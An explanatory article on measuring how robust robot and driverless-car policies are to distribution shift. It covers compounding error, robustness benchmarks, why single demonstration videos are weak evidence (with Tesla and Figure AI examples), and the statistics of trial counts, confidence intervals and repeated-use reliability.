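# Evaluating the robustness of autonomous systems under distribution shift

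## What does it mean for an autonomous system to be robust to changed conditions?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without step-by-step human control. Robot arms, delivery robots, drones and driverless cars are examples. Engineers train or tune such a system for some range of conditions, and it often does worse outside that range. In ordinary usage, a system is robust if its performance holds up when conditions change. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, define robustness similarly, as maintaining task performance under disturbances and changes. To measure robustness in this sense, an evaluator first has to specify the system, the task and the changes.

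### The closed loop and compounding errors

A system's policy is the rule that turns what it senses into actions. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but many robots now learn one by imitation, in which a neural network trains on recorded demonstrations until it reproduces the demonstrator's actions.

The policy works in a loop. Cameras, joint sensors and touch sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, the policy selects an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors then measure a world that the action has changed. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The gripper might close without securing the cup because the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp did not suit the cup, or the arm moved too late. In each case, the next camera image shows an empty closed gripper beside a cup, and a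 collection of successful demonstrations may contain nothing like it.

A robot's actions affect its later inputs, unlike the outputs of a program that labels photographs. For example, a driving policy that steers slightly wide on one bend brings the car to the next bend nearer the kerb. If the demonstrator it learned from always kept to the middle of the lane, the training data contain no examples of returning there. The policy's next action is then likely to be worse and the car drifts further, a problem researchers call compounding error.

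*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard account of how badly mistakes can compound. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert visited, and the task lasts T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. But after one mistake, the policy may face unfamiliar observations and go wrong on every remaining step. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, with probability at most ε at each, and can lead to up to T mistakes in all, so the expected number is at most T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, the expected number is 0.1 if mistakes don't affect later steps and can be as high as 10 if they do.

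Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It runs the learned policy, records which actions the expert would choose in the situations the policy reached, and adds those examples to the training data. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps.

A robot's actions are mostly continuous quantities such as speeds and forces, for which the theoretical results are less favorable. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that for some control problems, a policy that imitates an expert has an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the physical system damps out disturbances on its own. The proof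 covers smooth, deterministic policies that learn from demonstrations alone. The problem does not arise when the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, and more complex policies can avoid it in the cases studied.

These are worst cases and do not predict how any particular robot will behave. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why robot policies often do better when they carry out several planned actions before taking in a new observation. The usual explanation is that making fewer decisions gives errors fewer chances to compound. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, compounding error had some effect, but measures against it changed the results much less than replacing a demonstrator who drew on memory of earlier steps with one whose actions depended only on the present scene.

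Evaluators need to run the policy in the loop. Checking its predictions against recorded demonstrations held back from training is much easier, but *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how the prediction error can diverge dramatically from performance in use. This typically happens when a policy receives its own previous action as an input. In recordings the previous action predicts the next one very well, since a car that is braking usually goes on braking, but in use the previous action is the policy's own and may be a mistake. The basic unit of evidence is therefore the trial, which is one attempt at a task from a set starting condition to success, failure or time-out.

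### Kinds of distribution shift

Nominal conditions are test conditions from the same range as the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions of use, and researchers call tests under a shift out-of-distribution. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses "covariate shift" for the drift into unfamiliar states described above. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026), however, does not count that drift as a shift, because the world still works as it did and only the policy's errors have led the system into new states. This narrower usage is more helpful for testing because it separates changed conditions from compounding error. A robot can fail through compounding error in nominal conditions, and a real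 shift can cause the small first error that starts the drift.

In an **observation shift**, the same scene produces different sensor data. Glare is a familiar cause. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator asked Tesla for information about the possible failure of FSD (Supervised) to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* lists sun glare, fog and dust among the conditions and reports nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. FSD (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, with a human responsible for the car, but a driverless car that relies on cameras faces the same problem.

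A robot that performs well under normal conditions can fail when its camera is moved. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a robustness test built on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms. One policy tested, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 98.5% of nominal trials but in only 6.3% when the camera setup was changed before the start.

In a **dynamics** shift, the same action in the same situation has a different physical result. A drone tuned without cargo climbs more slowly at the same thrust once it carries a parcel, a gust pushes it off course, and a wheeled robot needs more room to stop on a wet floor. The camera image may still look ordinary because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. Movement in the scene counts as a shift only when the rule governing it changes. In an example from Wibowo and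 colleagues, obstacles normally move one cell per step, and a shift occurs when that rule changes, for instance to two cells per step.

The task or the object can change after training. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) describes tests in which a robot arm that had learned to place a carrot received a sausage, and one that had learned to slot a marker into a holder received a thinner pen. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) includes a harder case, in which testers took a task of putting a book in a caddy and replaced the book with a different kind of object. The paper ranks this as the most severe shift of its type and concludes that further trial-and-error learning could not fix it without new demonstrations or interaction with the new object.

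A system that scores well in nominal conditions may still not be robust to changed ones. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that policies with high LIBERO scores still went through the original grasping motion after testers removed the target object. The paper adds that these observations do not prove memorization.

Any of the changes above can also happen in the middle of a task. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of simulated runs that began identically. In one run of each pair, a single thing changed as the gripper neared an object, such as the target's position, the camera's position or the lighting. Over 8,000 pairs, the change lowered the success rate of each of the fourteen policies by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. Many current policies plan several actions at a time, so the arm may continue with actions planned before the change.

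Timing can matter as much as the kind of change. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the receptacle changed position before the start and in 29.2% when it changed position during the run. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6.3% success when they came before the start and 60.8% when they came during the run. The changes being compared were of the same kind but not necessarily the same size, so some of these gaps may exist because one version was harsher. Even so, a test with changes only before the start would be a poor predictor of how a system handles later ones.

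Operators cannot always find a shift in their logs, either. Wibowo and colleagues describe a robot that starts on the left 70% of the time, with a camera that reports the side correctly. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The first image still shows "left" in 70% of runs, so the discrepancy can appear only when the robot moves. This is one reason to introduce changes deliberately in a test, so that the evaluator knows what changed.

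### Robustness methods and adaptation methods

Developers can prepare a system for shift in two broad ways. A robustness method is a change made before deployment so that a fixed policy can handle the shift. In domain randomization, a common robustness method, developers vary the appearance or physical parameters of the training environment in the hope that real conditions fall within the variation. An adaptation method changes the policy or its inputs during deployment in response to shift. For the drone with the parcel, training on many simulated payloads would be a robustness method, and estimating the payload in flight to correct the thrust would be an adaptation method.

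The line between robustness and adaptation is a little blurred, because every closed-loop robot responds to new observations. A robot doesn't change its policy just by updating its estimate of where a cup is. However, Wibowo and colleagues count a system as adapting if it uses experience gathered after the shift to learn different behaviour, even if its neural network's parameters stay fixed.

A fixed policy has one success rate in a given set of conditions, but an adapting system's success rate can depend on how long ago the shift occurred. A single average may mix a bad first hour with a good second one, so evaluators need to measure the initial drop in success rate and the later recovery separately.

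### What an evaluation estimates

Robustness evaluations aim to estimate a specific system's expected success over a specified set of conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the policy's average performance over a stated distribution of environments, which can differ in objects, lighting, starting positions and so on. For tasks that either succeed or fail, this average is the share of trials that would succeed if one could keep sampling environments and running trials forever. According to Badithela and colleagues, most studies instead report a success rate from a small number of trials, such as 20 to 40.

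Identifying the system requires more than naming its training method, because two runs of the same method can produce policies that behave differently. A result therefore applies primarily to a checkpoint, meaning one particular trained copy. Numerical precision and computing hardware also matter. Wibowo and colleagues treat a change in either as a possible source of shift, since it can alter which actions the same parameters produce.

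The conditions need just as much care, because a system's overall failure rate depends on how often each condition occurs. A hypothetical delivery robot fails in 1% of ordinary runs and 30% of runs in glare. If glare makes up 2% of runs, the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%. If the robot moves to a city where glare makes up 20% of runs, the rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 30%, or 6.8%. The overall failure rate has more than quadrupled, even though the robot is the same.

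The mix of conditions can also determine which of two robots is better. A second robot might fail in 2% of ordinary runs and 10% of runs in glare. If glare makes up 2% of runs, the second robot fails about 2.2% of the time, more often than the original. If glare makes up 20% of runs, it fails 3.6% of the time, much less often than the original. The two robots fail equally often when glare makes up a little under 5% of runs.

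The ranking of actual policies also depends on the test conditions. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a policy named FastWAM succeeded in 97.8% of trials under nominal conditions, compared with 93.3% for another policy, π0.5. When conditions changed during the run, FastWAM succeeded in 70.1% and π0.5 in 73.8%. FastWAM also succeeded in 87.5% of trials when testers altered the robot's configuration before the start, but in 5.2% when they altered its observations. Robustness can therefore be measured only against a stated set of conditions, and a result supports a claim only about the conditions that the test covered.

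### Four statistical terms

Suppose engineers retrain the delivery robot on images with glare and want to know whether its 30% failure rate in glare has fallen.

Testing whether a method improves robustness requires a **baseline**, which is the same system without that method and with everything else kept the same. For a robot trained to handle glare, the baseline is the robot without that training, tested on the same routes in the same light. If the retrained robot also has a new camera, evaluators cannot tell whether the training or the camera helped.

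Each robot's observed failure rate is an estimate, and a **confidence interval** gives a range around it. The usual 95% interval is calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value at least 95% of the time if the whole experiment were repeated many times. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, one standard method gives a range from about 68% to 99% for its success rate. A range from 0% to 100% would always contain the true value, as Badithela and colleagues remark, so a useful interval also has to be narrow. The interval accounts only for chance variation within the conditions sampled, so if the robot was never tested in glare, the interval doesn't cover how glare would affect it.

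In a **hypothesis test**, the engineers assume that the retraining made no difference and calculate the probability that chance alone would then produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 5%, they reject the assumption. If it is above the threshold, they have not shown that the two robots are equal, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

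**Statistical power** is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose the retraining halves the failure rate in glare, from 30% to 15%, an improvement most operators would welcome. An experiment with 20 trials of each robot would detect this improvement at most about one time in five, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the retraining had no effect.

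## Why is one successful demonstration weak evidence?

Developers often introduce a robot with a video of it completing a task once. Even 20 trials each of two robots are usually too few to detect that one fails half as often as the other, so a single trial is very weak evidence of how reliable a robot is.

### What one success implies

Suppose a robot attempts a task once and succeeds. The one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is the lowest rate at which a robot would do this well at least 5% of the time. The chance of succeeding in a single trial is the success rate itself, so the lower bound is 5%. By this standard, success rates of 6% and 99% are both plausible after one success.

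If a robot's true success rate is either 90% or 30%, a single success is three times as likely at the higher rate. A viewer who thought both rates equally likely beforehand should now be 75% confident in the higher one. A viewer who started at 10%, because few robots of this kind work well, should only move to 25%. A failure would have been stronger evidence, since it is seven times as likely at the lower rate.

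This assumes that the developer made one attempt and would have published it whatever happened. If the developer films ten attempts and publishes the best, a robot that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of at least one success. The 90% robot is almost certain to have one, so the ratio of their chances falls from 3 to about 1.03, and the video hardly helps to tell them apart. Even a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. Viewers who don't know the number of attempts cannot tell how much to discount the video.

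### What viewers cannot see in a video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. According to its tagline, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video as evidence that "Tesla drives itself". In a July 2022 deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified that the team had chosen the route in advance and used a 3D map of it (*Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, Reuters, published by KSL). He also said that drivers took control during test runs, and that a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot when the team tried to show it parking with nobody inside. Tesla and Musk mentioned none of these problems in the video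 or in public comments, according to Fortune (2023).

Elluswamy also testified that the video did not show how Autopilot performed in production cars at the time. A buyer who watched it therefore saw a different system, on a route prepared for it, without knowing how many runs had gone wrong.

The conditions chosen for a demonstration can make a system look more reliable than it is, even when nobody intends to deceive. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of two policies that folded a T-shirt with a pair of robot arms, five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials overall. Both succeeded in every trial from three of the arrangements, so a video of any of those trials would have shown a successful fold. From the other two arrangements, they succeeded in only three and five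 trials out of ten.

The researchers then reorganised their lab and tested the first policy again from four of the same arrangements. It had previously succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from those arrangements, but it now failed in all eight. Four of the eight failures came from arrangements in which it had always succeeded before. If the reorganisation had made no difference, the chance of eight failures would have been roughly 0.2%. A genuine video of the robot succeeding the week before would not have shown how well it performed in the rearranged room.

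If a policy was trained on demonstrations recorded in the same room and with the same objects as the video, the video shows a trial in nominal conditions, however untidy the room looks. The people who recorded the demonstrations also know how to position the robot and its surroundings for the best chance of success, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that someone else run the evaluation.

Footage alone often cannot show who is controlling a robot. When Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, streamed its machines at work in May 2026, some viewers concluded that people were operating them remotely, partly because one robot touched its head as if adjusting a virtual-reality headset. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* doubts this, and a head movement is poor evidence. But a video of a remotely operated robot could look much the same.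 It would show only that the robot's body can do the task, because a person would be making the decisions that the policy is supposed to make.

Editing can also hide how slow a robot is. In a video played at four times normal speed, a grasp that took twelve seconds seems to take three, and pauses long enough to hold up a conveyor belt become hard to notice.

Viewers may also disagree about whether a trial succeeded. Three of the researchers on the T-shirt study watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate over the table and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the trial a failure and the third called it a success. Without a written definition of success beforehand, whoever publishes the video can count a disputed trial as a success.

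### A long live demonstration

Figure AI's stream avoided several of these problems. It began with a challenge from Scott Walter, who works for an investment fund and had argued that humanoid robots would be of limited use until they could complete an eight-hour shift at human pace. Brett Adcock, Figure AI's chief executive, promised a livestream for the next day, according to Money.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи вече са на пълно работно време в склад*. The robots had to pick up packages and place them barcode-down on a conveyor belt. Because the company had announced the test beforehand and broadcast it live, it could not discard a failed attempt.

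The company continued the demonstration past the first eight hours, and by the 24-hour mark the robots had sorted more than 28,000 packages. Adcock claimed that they had run autonomously and continuously "without failure", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. But viewers had seen mistakes. The roboticist Ayanna Howard pointed out packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the conveyor, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. Infobae's *Robots humanoides trabajaron 24 horas, lo transmitieron en vivo* (2026) describes boxes that fell to the floor and that the robot did not pick up.

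Adcock's claim and these observations are compatible if "failure" means that the whole operation stopped. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reported that an earlier version of the system turned labels the right way about 95% of the time. If the robots in the stream did no better, about 1,400 of 28,000 packages would have had labels facing the wrong way without the operation ever stopping. A robot that detected a fault could also leave the line and call for a replacement. An evaluator measuring the reliability of individual robots might count each swap as a failure, while a warehouse manager might not.

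The package count also makes the test look more varied than it was. According to techAU's *Figure’s fleet of Humanoid Robots just sorted 80,000 packages in 64 hours*, the robots worked in Figure AI's own building, where the conveyor carried sorted packages back to the top of the chute to be sorted again. If the loop had held 500 packages, the robots would have sorted each one about 160 times in those 64 hours. The run is good evidence that the robots could keep handling those packages in that building, but much weaker evidence that they could handle unfamiliar packages or work in another warehouse.

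Figure AI did provide one comparison, a ten-hour contest in which a human intern sorted 12,924 packages and a robot sorted 12,732 (ProPakistani, 2026). The totals are a useful benchmark for speed, but they do not show how many barcodes each contestant left facing the wrong way. A human benchmark also cannot serve as the baseline for judging a change to the robot's training.

Results can look quite different when someone other than the developer picks the tasks. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI systems on robots in places such as homes, libraries and factories. Across 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, in which evaluators did not know which system was which, all the systems struggled to complete tasks reliably. In a separate test, the researchers gave policies 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site with the same robot. On five tasks for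 a humanoid robot, no policy completed any task, although average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. A clip of a few seconds from those trials could probably still have looked impressive. The study did not include Figure AI's robots, so its results do not contradict the livestream, but they are a reason not to generalise from one well-practised task.

### What a demonstration can establish

A single genuine success proves that something is possible. The livestream showed that humanoid robots could sort packages for eight hours at roughly human speed. Because three robots took turns, it showed this for a small fleet, not for one machine working a full shift.

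Elluswamy similarly defended the 2016 Tesla video as an attempt "to portray what was possible to build into the system". That is a legitimate purpose for a video, but viewers have to know what made the result possible. A successful drive with a 3D map of the route can show only that the car could complete that route with such a map, not that it could have managed an unmapped street.

A single failure can likewise disprove a claim that a system never fails. Early in Figure AI's stream, a robot let a box through with the wrong side down, which refutes any claim that the robots always turn packages correctly. But the error does not show how often this happens, because it could be a one-in-a-hundred event or a one-in-ten-thousand event that happened to come early.

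Claims of improvement under distribution shift are harder to support because they concern the difference between two success rates in changed conditions. Suppose the developers retrain the delivery robot that fails in 30% of runs in glare, then publish a video of it completing a run in glare. The robot would succeed 70% of the time if the retraining did nothing and 85% of the time if it halved the failure rate. A success is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the retraining halved the failure rate, which makes it very weak evidence of improvement. A failure would be twice as likely if the retraining did nothing, which is also weak evidence.

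A side-by-side video in which the original robot fails and the retrained one succeeds is more persuasive but not much more informative. Suppose again that the retraining did nothing and that the two robots' outcomes are independent. A pair of runs then comes out this way 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), so developers who film ten pairs have about a 91% chance of getting at least one such pair. If the retraining had halved the failure rate, the chance would be about 95%.

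### What has to accompany a video

A video can illustrate a result, but viewers need four further pieces of information before they can treat it as data about performance:

- **Attempts.** The developer should report every attempt, including abandoned ones, along with the definition of success and how they chose the clip.
- **Conditions.** These include the starting positions, objects, lighting and location, and whether any of them appeared in the training data. A claim about shift also has to specify what changed and by how much.
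- **Human interventions.** Remote control, takeovers by a safety driver, manual resets and replacement robots all belong here, with a rule for which of them count as failures.
- **Baseline results.** The baseline has to attempt the same task in the same conditions, ideally with evaluators who do not know which version they are scoring.

Figure AI's technical report on the earlier parcel system meets some of these requirements. The company compared versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data, which provides baselines that a video alone lacks. Going from 10 to 60 hours of demonstrations raised the share of correctly turned labels from 88.2% to 94.4% and cut the average handling time from 6.84 to 4.31 seconds. But Figure did not report how many packages each version handled. Chance could easily explain the difference in accuracy if each version handled 100 packages, but would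 be very unlikely to explain it if each handled 1,000.

The report's summary also pairs an accuracy of about 95% with a handling time of 4.05 seconds. In the detailed results, however, the version with 94.4% accuracy took 4.31 seconds, and the company describes the faster version's accuracy only as above 92%. The company did not report a separate test on packages or surroundings that differed from the training data, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether more demonstrations made the system robust to shift.

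An adequate caption for the delivery robot's clip could be short, for example: "The retrained robot failed in 30 of 200 runs in glare, on streets absent from its training data. The original robot failed in 60 of 200 runs on the same streets in the same light. A remote operator took over in 12 of the 400 runs, and those 12 count as failures. The clip shows one run, picked at random, at normal speed."

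## How many trials does a claimed failure rate need?

According to the caption of its clip, the delivery robot failed in 30 of 200 runs in glare, a rate of 15%. Another 200 runs would probably give a slightly different figure. The likely error in this estimate depends mainly on the number of trials, but also on whether the trials are independent and what the evaluator counts as a failure.

### The binomial model and its intervals

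Suppose a robot fails with the same probability p in every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is then

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. This is the binomial model. An evaluator knows n and k and has to work backwards to p.

The simplest interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed failure rate, p̂ = k/n, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It works badly for small samples. With 2 failures in 20 trials, it runs from −3% to 23%. With no failures in 20 trials, it has zero width, which would mean the true failure rate was certain to be zero.

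The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard error at each candidate value of p instead of at p̂. It contains every p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 failures in 20, this gives 2.8% to 30.1%.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial probabilities directly. For 2 failures in 20 trials, its upper end is the failure rate at which 2 or fewer failures would happen only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 2 or more would happen equally rarely. This gives a range of 1.2% to 31.7%, which is equivalent to the earlier success-rate range of 68% to 99% for 18 successes in 20. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, so it is usually wider than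 the Wilson interval, whose coverage is close to 95% on average but somewhat lower for some true rates. The exact interval is probably the better choice for a safety claim.

With either method, 20 trials give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, calculates how many trials the Wilson interval needs when the observed rate is 50%, the rate that requires the most trials. A margin of 20 percentage points either side takes 21 trials, 10 points takes 93, and 5 points takes 381, so halving the margin takes roughly four times as many trials. Detecting a 10-point difference between two systems takes more trials than measuring each system's rate to within 10 points, as the next section explains.

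Published experiments are often smaller. Abuelsamen found a trial count in only 70 of the 113 papers. Among the 39 that gave a count for each task or condition on a real robot, the most common count was ten trials. If a robot succeeds in five of ten trials, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 24% to 76%.

These intervals also assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. Someone who keeps testing until the rate looks good will produce 95% intervals that miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. Intervals called confidence sequences allow for early stopping. Even when the number of trials is fixed, if a paper tests twelve methods on seven measures, about four of its 84 intervals should miss the true value by chance.

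### Zero failures and the rule of three

A robot that never fails in testing still has an unknown failure rate. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ. For large n, the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

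After 20 trials without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, and after 50 it is 5.8%. The rule of three approximates these bounds as 15% and 6%. To support a claim that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs 299 trials without a failure. For a claim of less than 0.1%, the evaluator needs nearly 3,000.

Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473. The evaluator has to choose between these plans before testing starts, because extending the test after each failure gives an unreliable robot extra chances to pass.

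A zero-failure test also rejects many robots that meet the claim. A robot that fails in 0.5% of trials has half the claimed 1% failure rate, but only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Even a robot that fails in 0.1% of trials would fail the test about a quarter of the time. Developers therefore need either a robot much better than the claim or a longer test that allows some failures.

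### Failures per mile

A driverless car operates continuously rather than in separate trials, so evaluators usually count failures per mile. The standard model is Poisson, which assumes that failures occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The chance of no failures in M miles is then e^(−λM), and setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on λ of about 3/M. For a delivery robot that covers 1,000 miles without failing, the bound is about 3 failures per 1,000 miles.

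*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to road deaths. It treats each mile as a binomial trial, which gives practically the same answer when failures are this rare. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, driverless cars would have to cover 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

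The requirement is much lower for more common events. The table uses Kalra and Paddock's human rates and their formula.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |

The required test distance also depends on the confidence level. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for individual components, and at that level the distance needed to support the claimed death rate falls to about 64 million miles.

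These figures are minimums because they assume that the cars have no failures. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate to within 20%. With x failures, the margin of error of a Poisson estimate is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human death rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years.

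No developer was close to driving these distances in 2016. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate of up to 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving alone before selling them.

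Fleets have grown enormously since then, and a later section covers their crash records, but the arithmetic still applies to any new system. It assumes that the cars stay the same throughout, so if an update changes how they drive, miles from before the update are weaker evidence about the cars now on the road. Simulation can reduce the number of trials needed by concentrating on dangerous situations, provided evaluators correct for how rare those situations are.

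### Trials that are not independent

The binomial and Poisson formulas overstate the evidence when trials resemble one another. Trials on the same day share the light and the camera calibration. Trials on the same robot share its worn joints, and an operator may place every object in much the same way. In the T-shirt experiment, more trials of the three arrangements in which both policies always succeeded would have added very little information about the other two arrangements.

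One trial can also change the conditions for the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes a simulator in which a robot performs one factory job after another without anyone resetting the scene. A container left in the wrong place may obstruct the next job, so one mistake can cause several failures. The paper recommends treating the whole run, rather than each job, as the unit of statistical analysis.

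Statisticians measure this kind of similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two trials in the same group are no more alike than two trials in different groups, and 1 if all trials in a group always end the same way. When n trials come in equal groups of m, each trial is correlated with m − 1 others, and the variance of the observed failure rate is larger than the binomial model predicts by a factor of

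1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. Suppose an evaluator runs ten trials in each of five setups, with ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 50 trials carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. If none of the 50 failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 15% instead of 5.8%.

Running more trials in the same five setups helps little. With 100 trials in each, the effective sample size rises from 18 to only 24, and it can never exceed 25 (5/ρ). If time allows, the evaluator would do much better to run one trial in each of 50 different setups.

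Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance. An alternative is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of trials. With five setups, the evaluator draws five at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the failure rate across all trials from each setup drawn. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these failure rates form the interval. The groups would be whole runs for a robot that works long shifts, and sites for a robot tested in many buildings.

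Suppose the five setups produce 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 failures in ten trials each, or 20% overall. Treating the 50 trials as independent gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 33%, while resampling whole setups gives a much wider interval of 0% to 56%. The second interval includes 0%, which can't be the true rate because the robot did fail, so five setups are too few for resampling to be reliable. Resampling also doesn't work when there are no failures, because every resample then has a failure rate of zero and the interval is 0% to 0%.

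Claims about unfamiliar objects need the same treatment, with trials grouped by object. Abuelsamen calculates that 20 new objects with five trials each give a margin of about 20 percentage points, even though there are 100 trials. This calculation counts each object as a single trial, which assumes ρ = 1, so the true margin may be narrower. Under the same assumption, a 10-point margin needs about 93 objects. Of the papers in the survey that gave a number of unseen objects, only seven used at least that many.

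### Reliability over repeated use

If a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. *HolidayFactory 1.0* gives a similar example, in which a factory robot with a 95% success rate per job has a 36% chance of completing 20 consecutive jobs. At 99% per job, the chance is 82%.

Pass^k is the probability of succeeding in all of k attempts at the same task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests software agents on requests from simulated customers, and they average it over tasks. Pass@k, common in tests of programming ability, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is practically 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can check eight drafts and keep one that works, but not a robot that drops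 a glass each time it fails.

Pass^k can also distinguish systems with the same average success rate. One robot might succeed 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, while another always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but pass^8 is 43% for the first robot and 90% for the second. An operator could avoid the second robot's failures by not assigning it the tenth task.

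Estimating pass^k takes at least k trials of each task. If c of n trials succeed, the unbiased estimate for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of sets of k trials that contain only successes. For 18 successes in 20 trials, this gives 35% for pass^8. Small errors in the estimated success rate compound over repeated attempts, so the exact interval of 68% to 99% for a single attempt becomes 5% to 91% for eight in a row. Twenty trials therefore provide very little information about reliability over eight uses.

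### What counts as a failure

All of these calculations start from a count of failures, which can change a great deal depending on how failure is defined. Abuelsamen cites one paper in which a grasp succeeds if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another that requires half a second in simulation. In a third paper, switching between two sets of thresholds could change the success rate for the same trials by nearly 20 percentage points. That difference is about twice the margin of error from 100 trials, and running more trials wouldn't reduce it.

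A definition of failure should refer to something observable in the world. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can go through the motions of washing a cup without getting it clean, so cleanliness has to be tested separately. But checking only the final state can miss errors along the way. In *RoboLab*, a set of 120 simulated household tasks, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) show a trial that counted as a success although the robot had dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in the bin by mistake. Their software therefore logs events such as wrong grasps and collisions separately.

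They also award partial credit for completed steps. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 29.7% of trials on simple tasks and 13.5% on complex ones, but its average partial-credit scores were similar, at 0.39 and 0.44. Partial credit helps developers find where a policy goes wrong, but a customer waiting for a parcel gets no benefit from a partly completed delivery.

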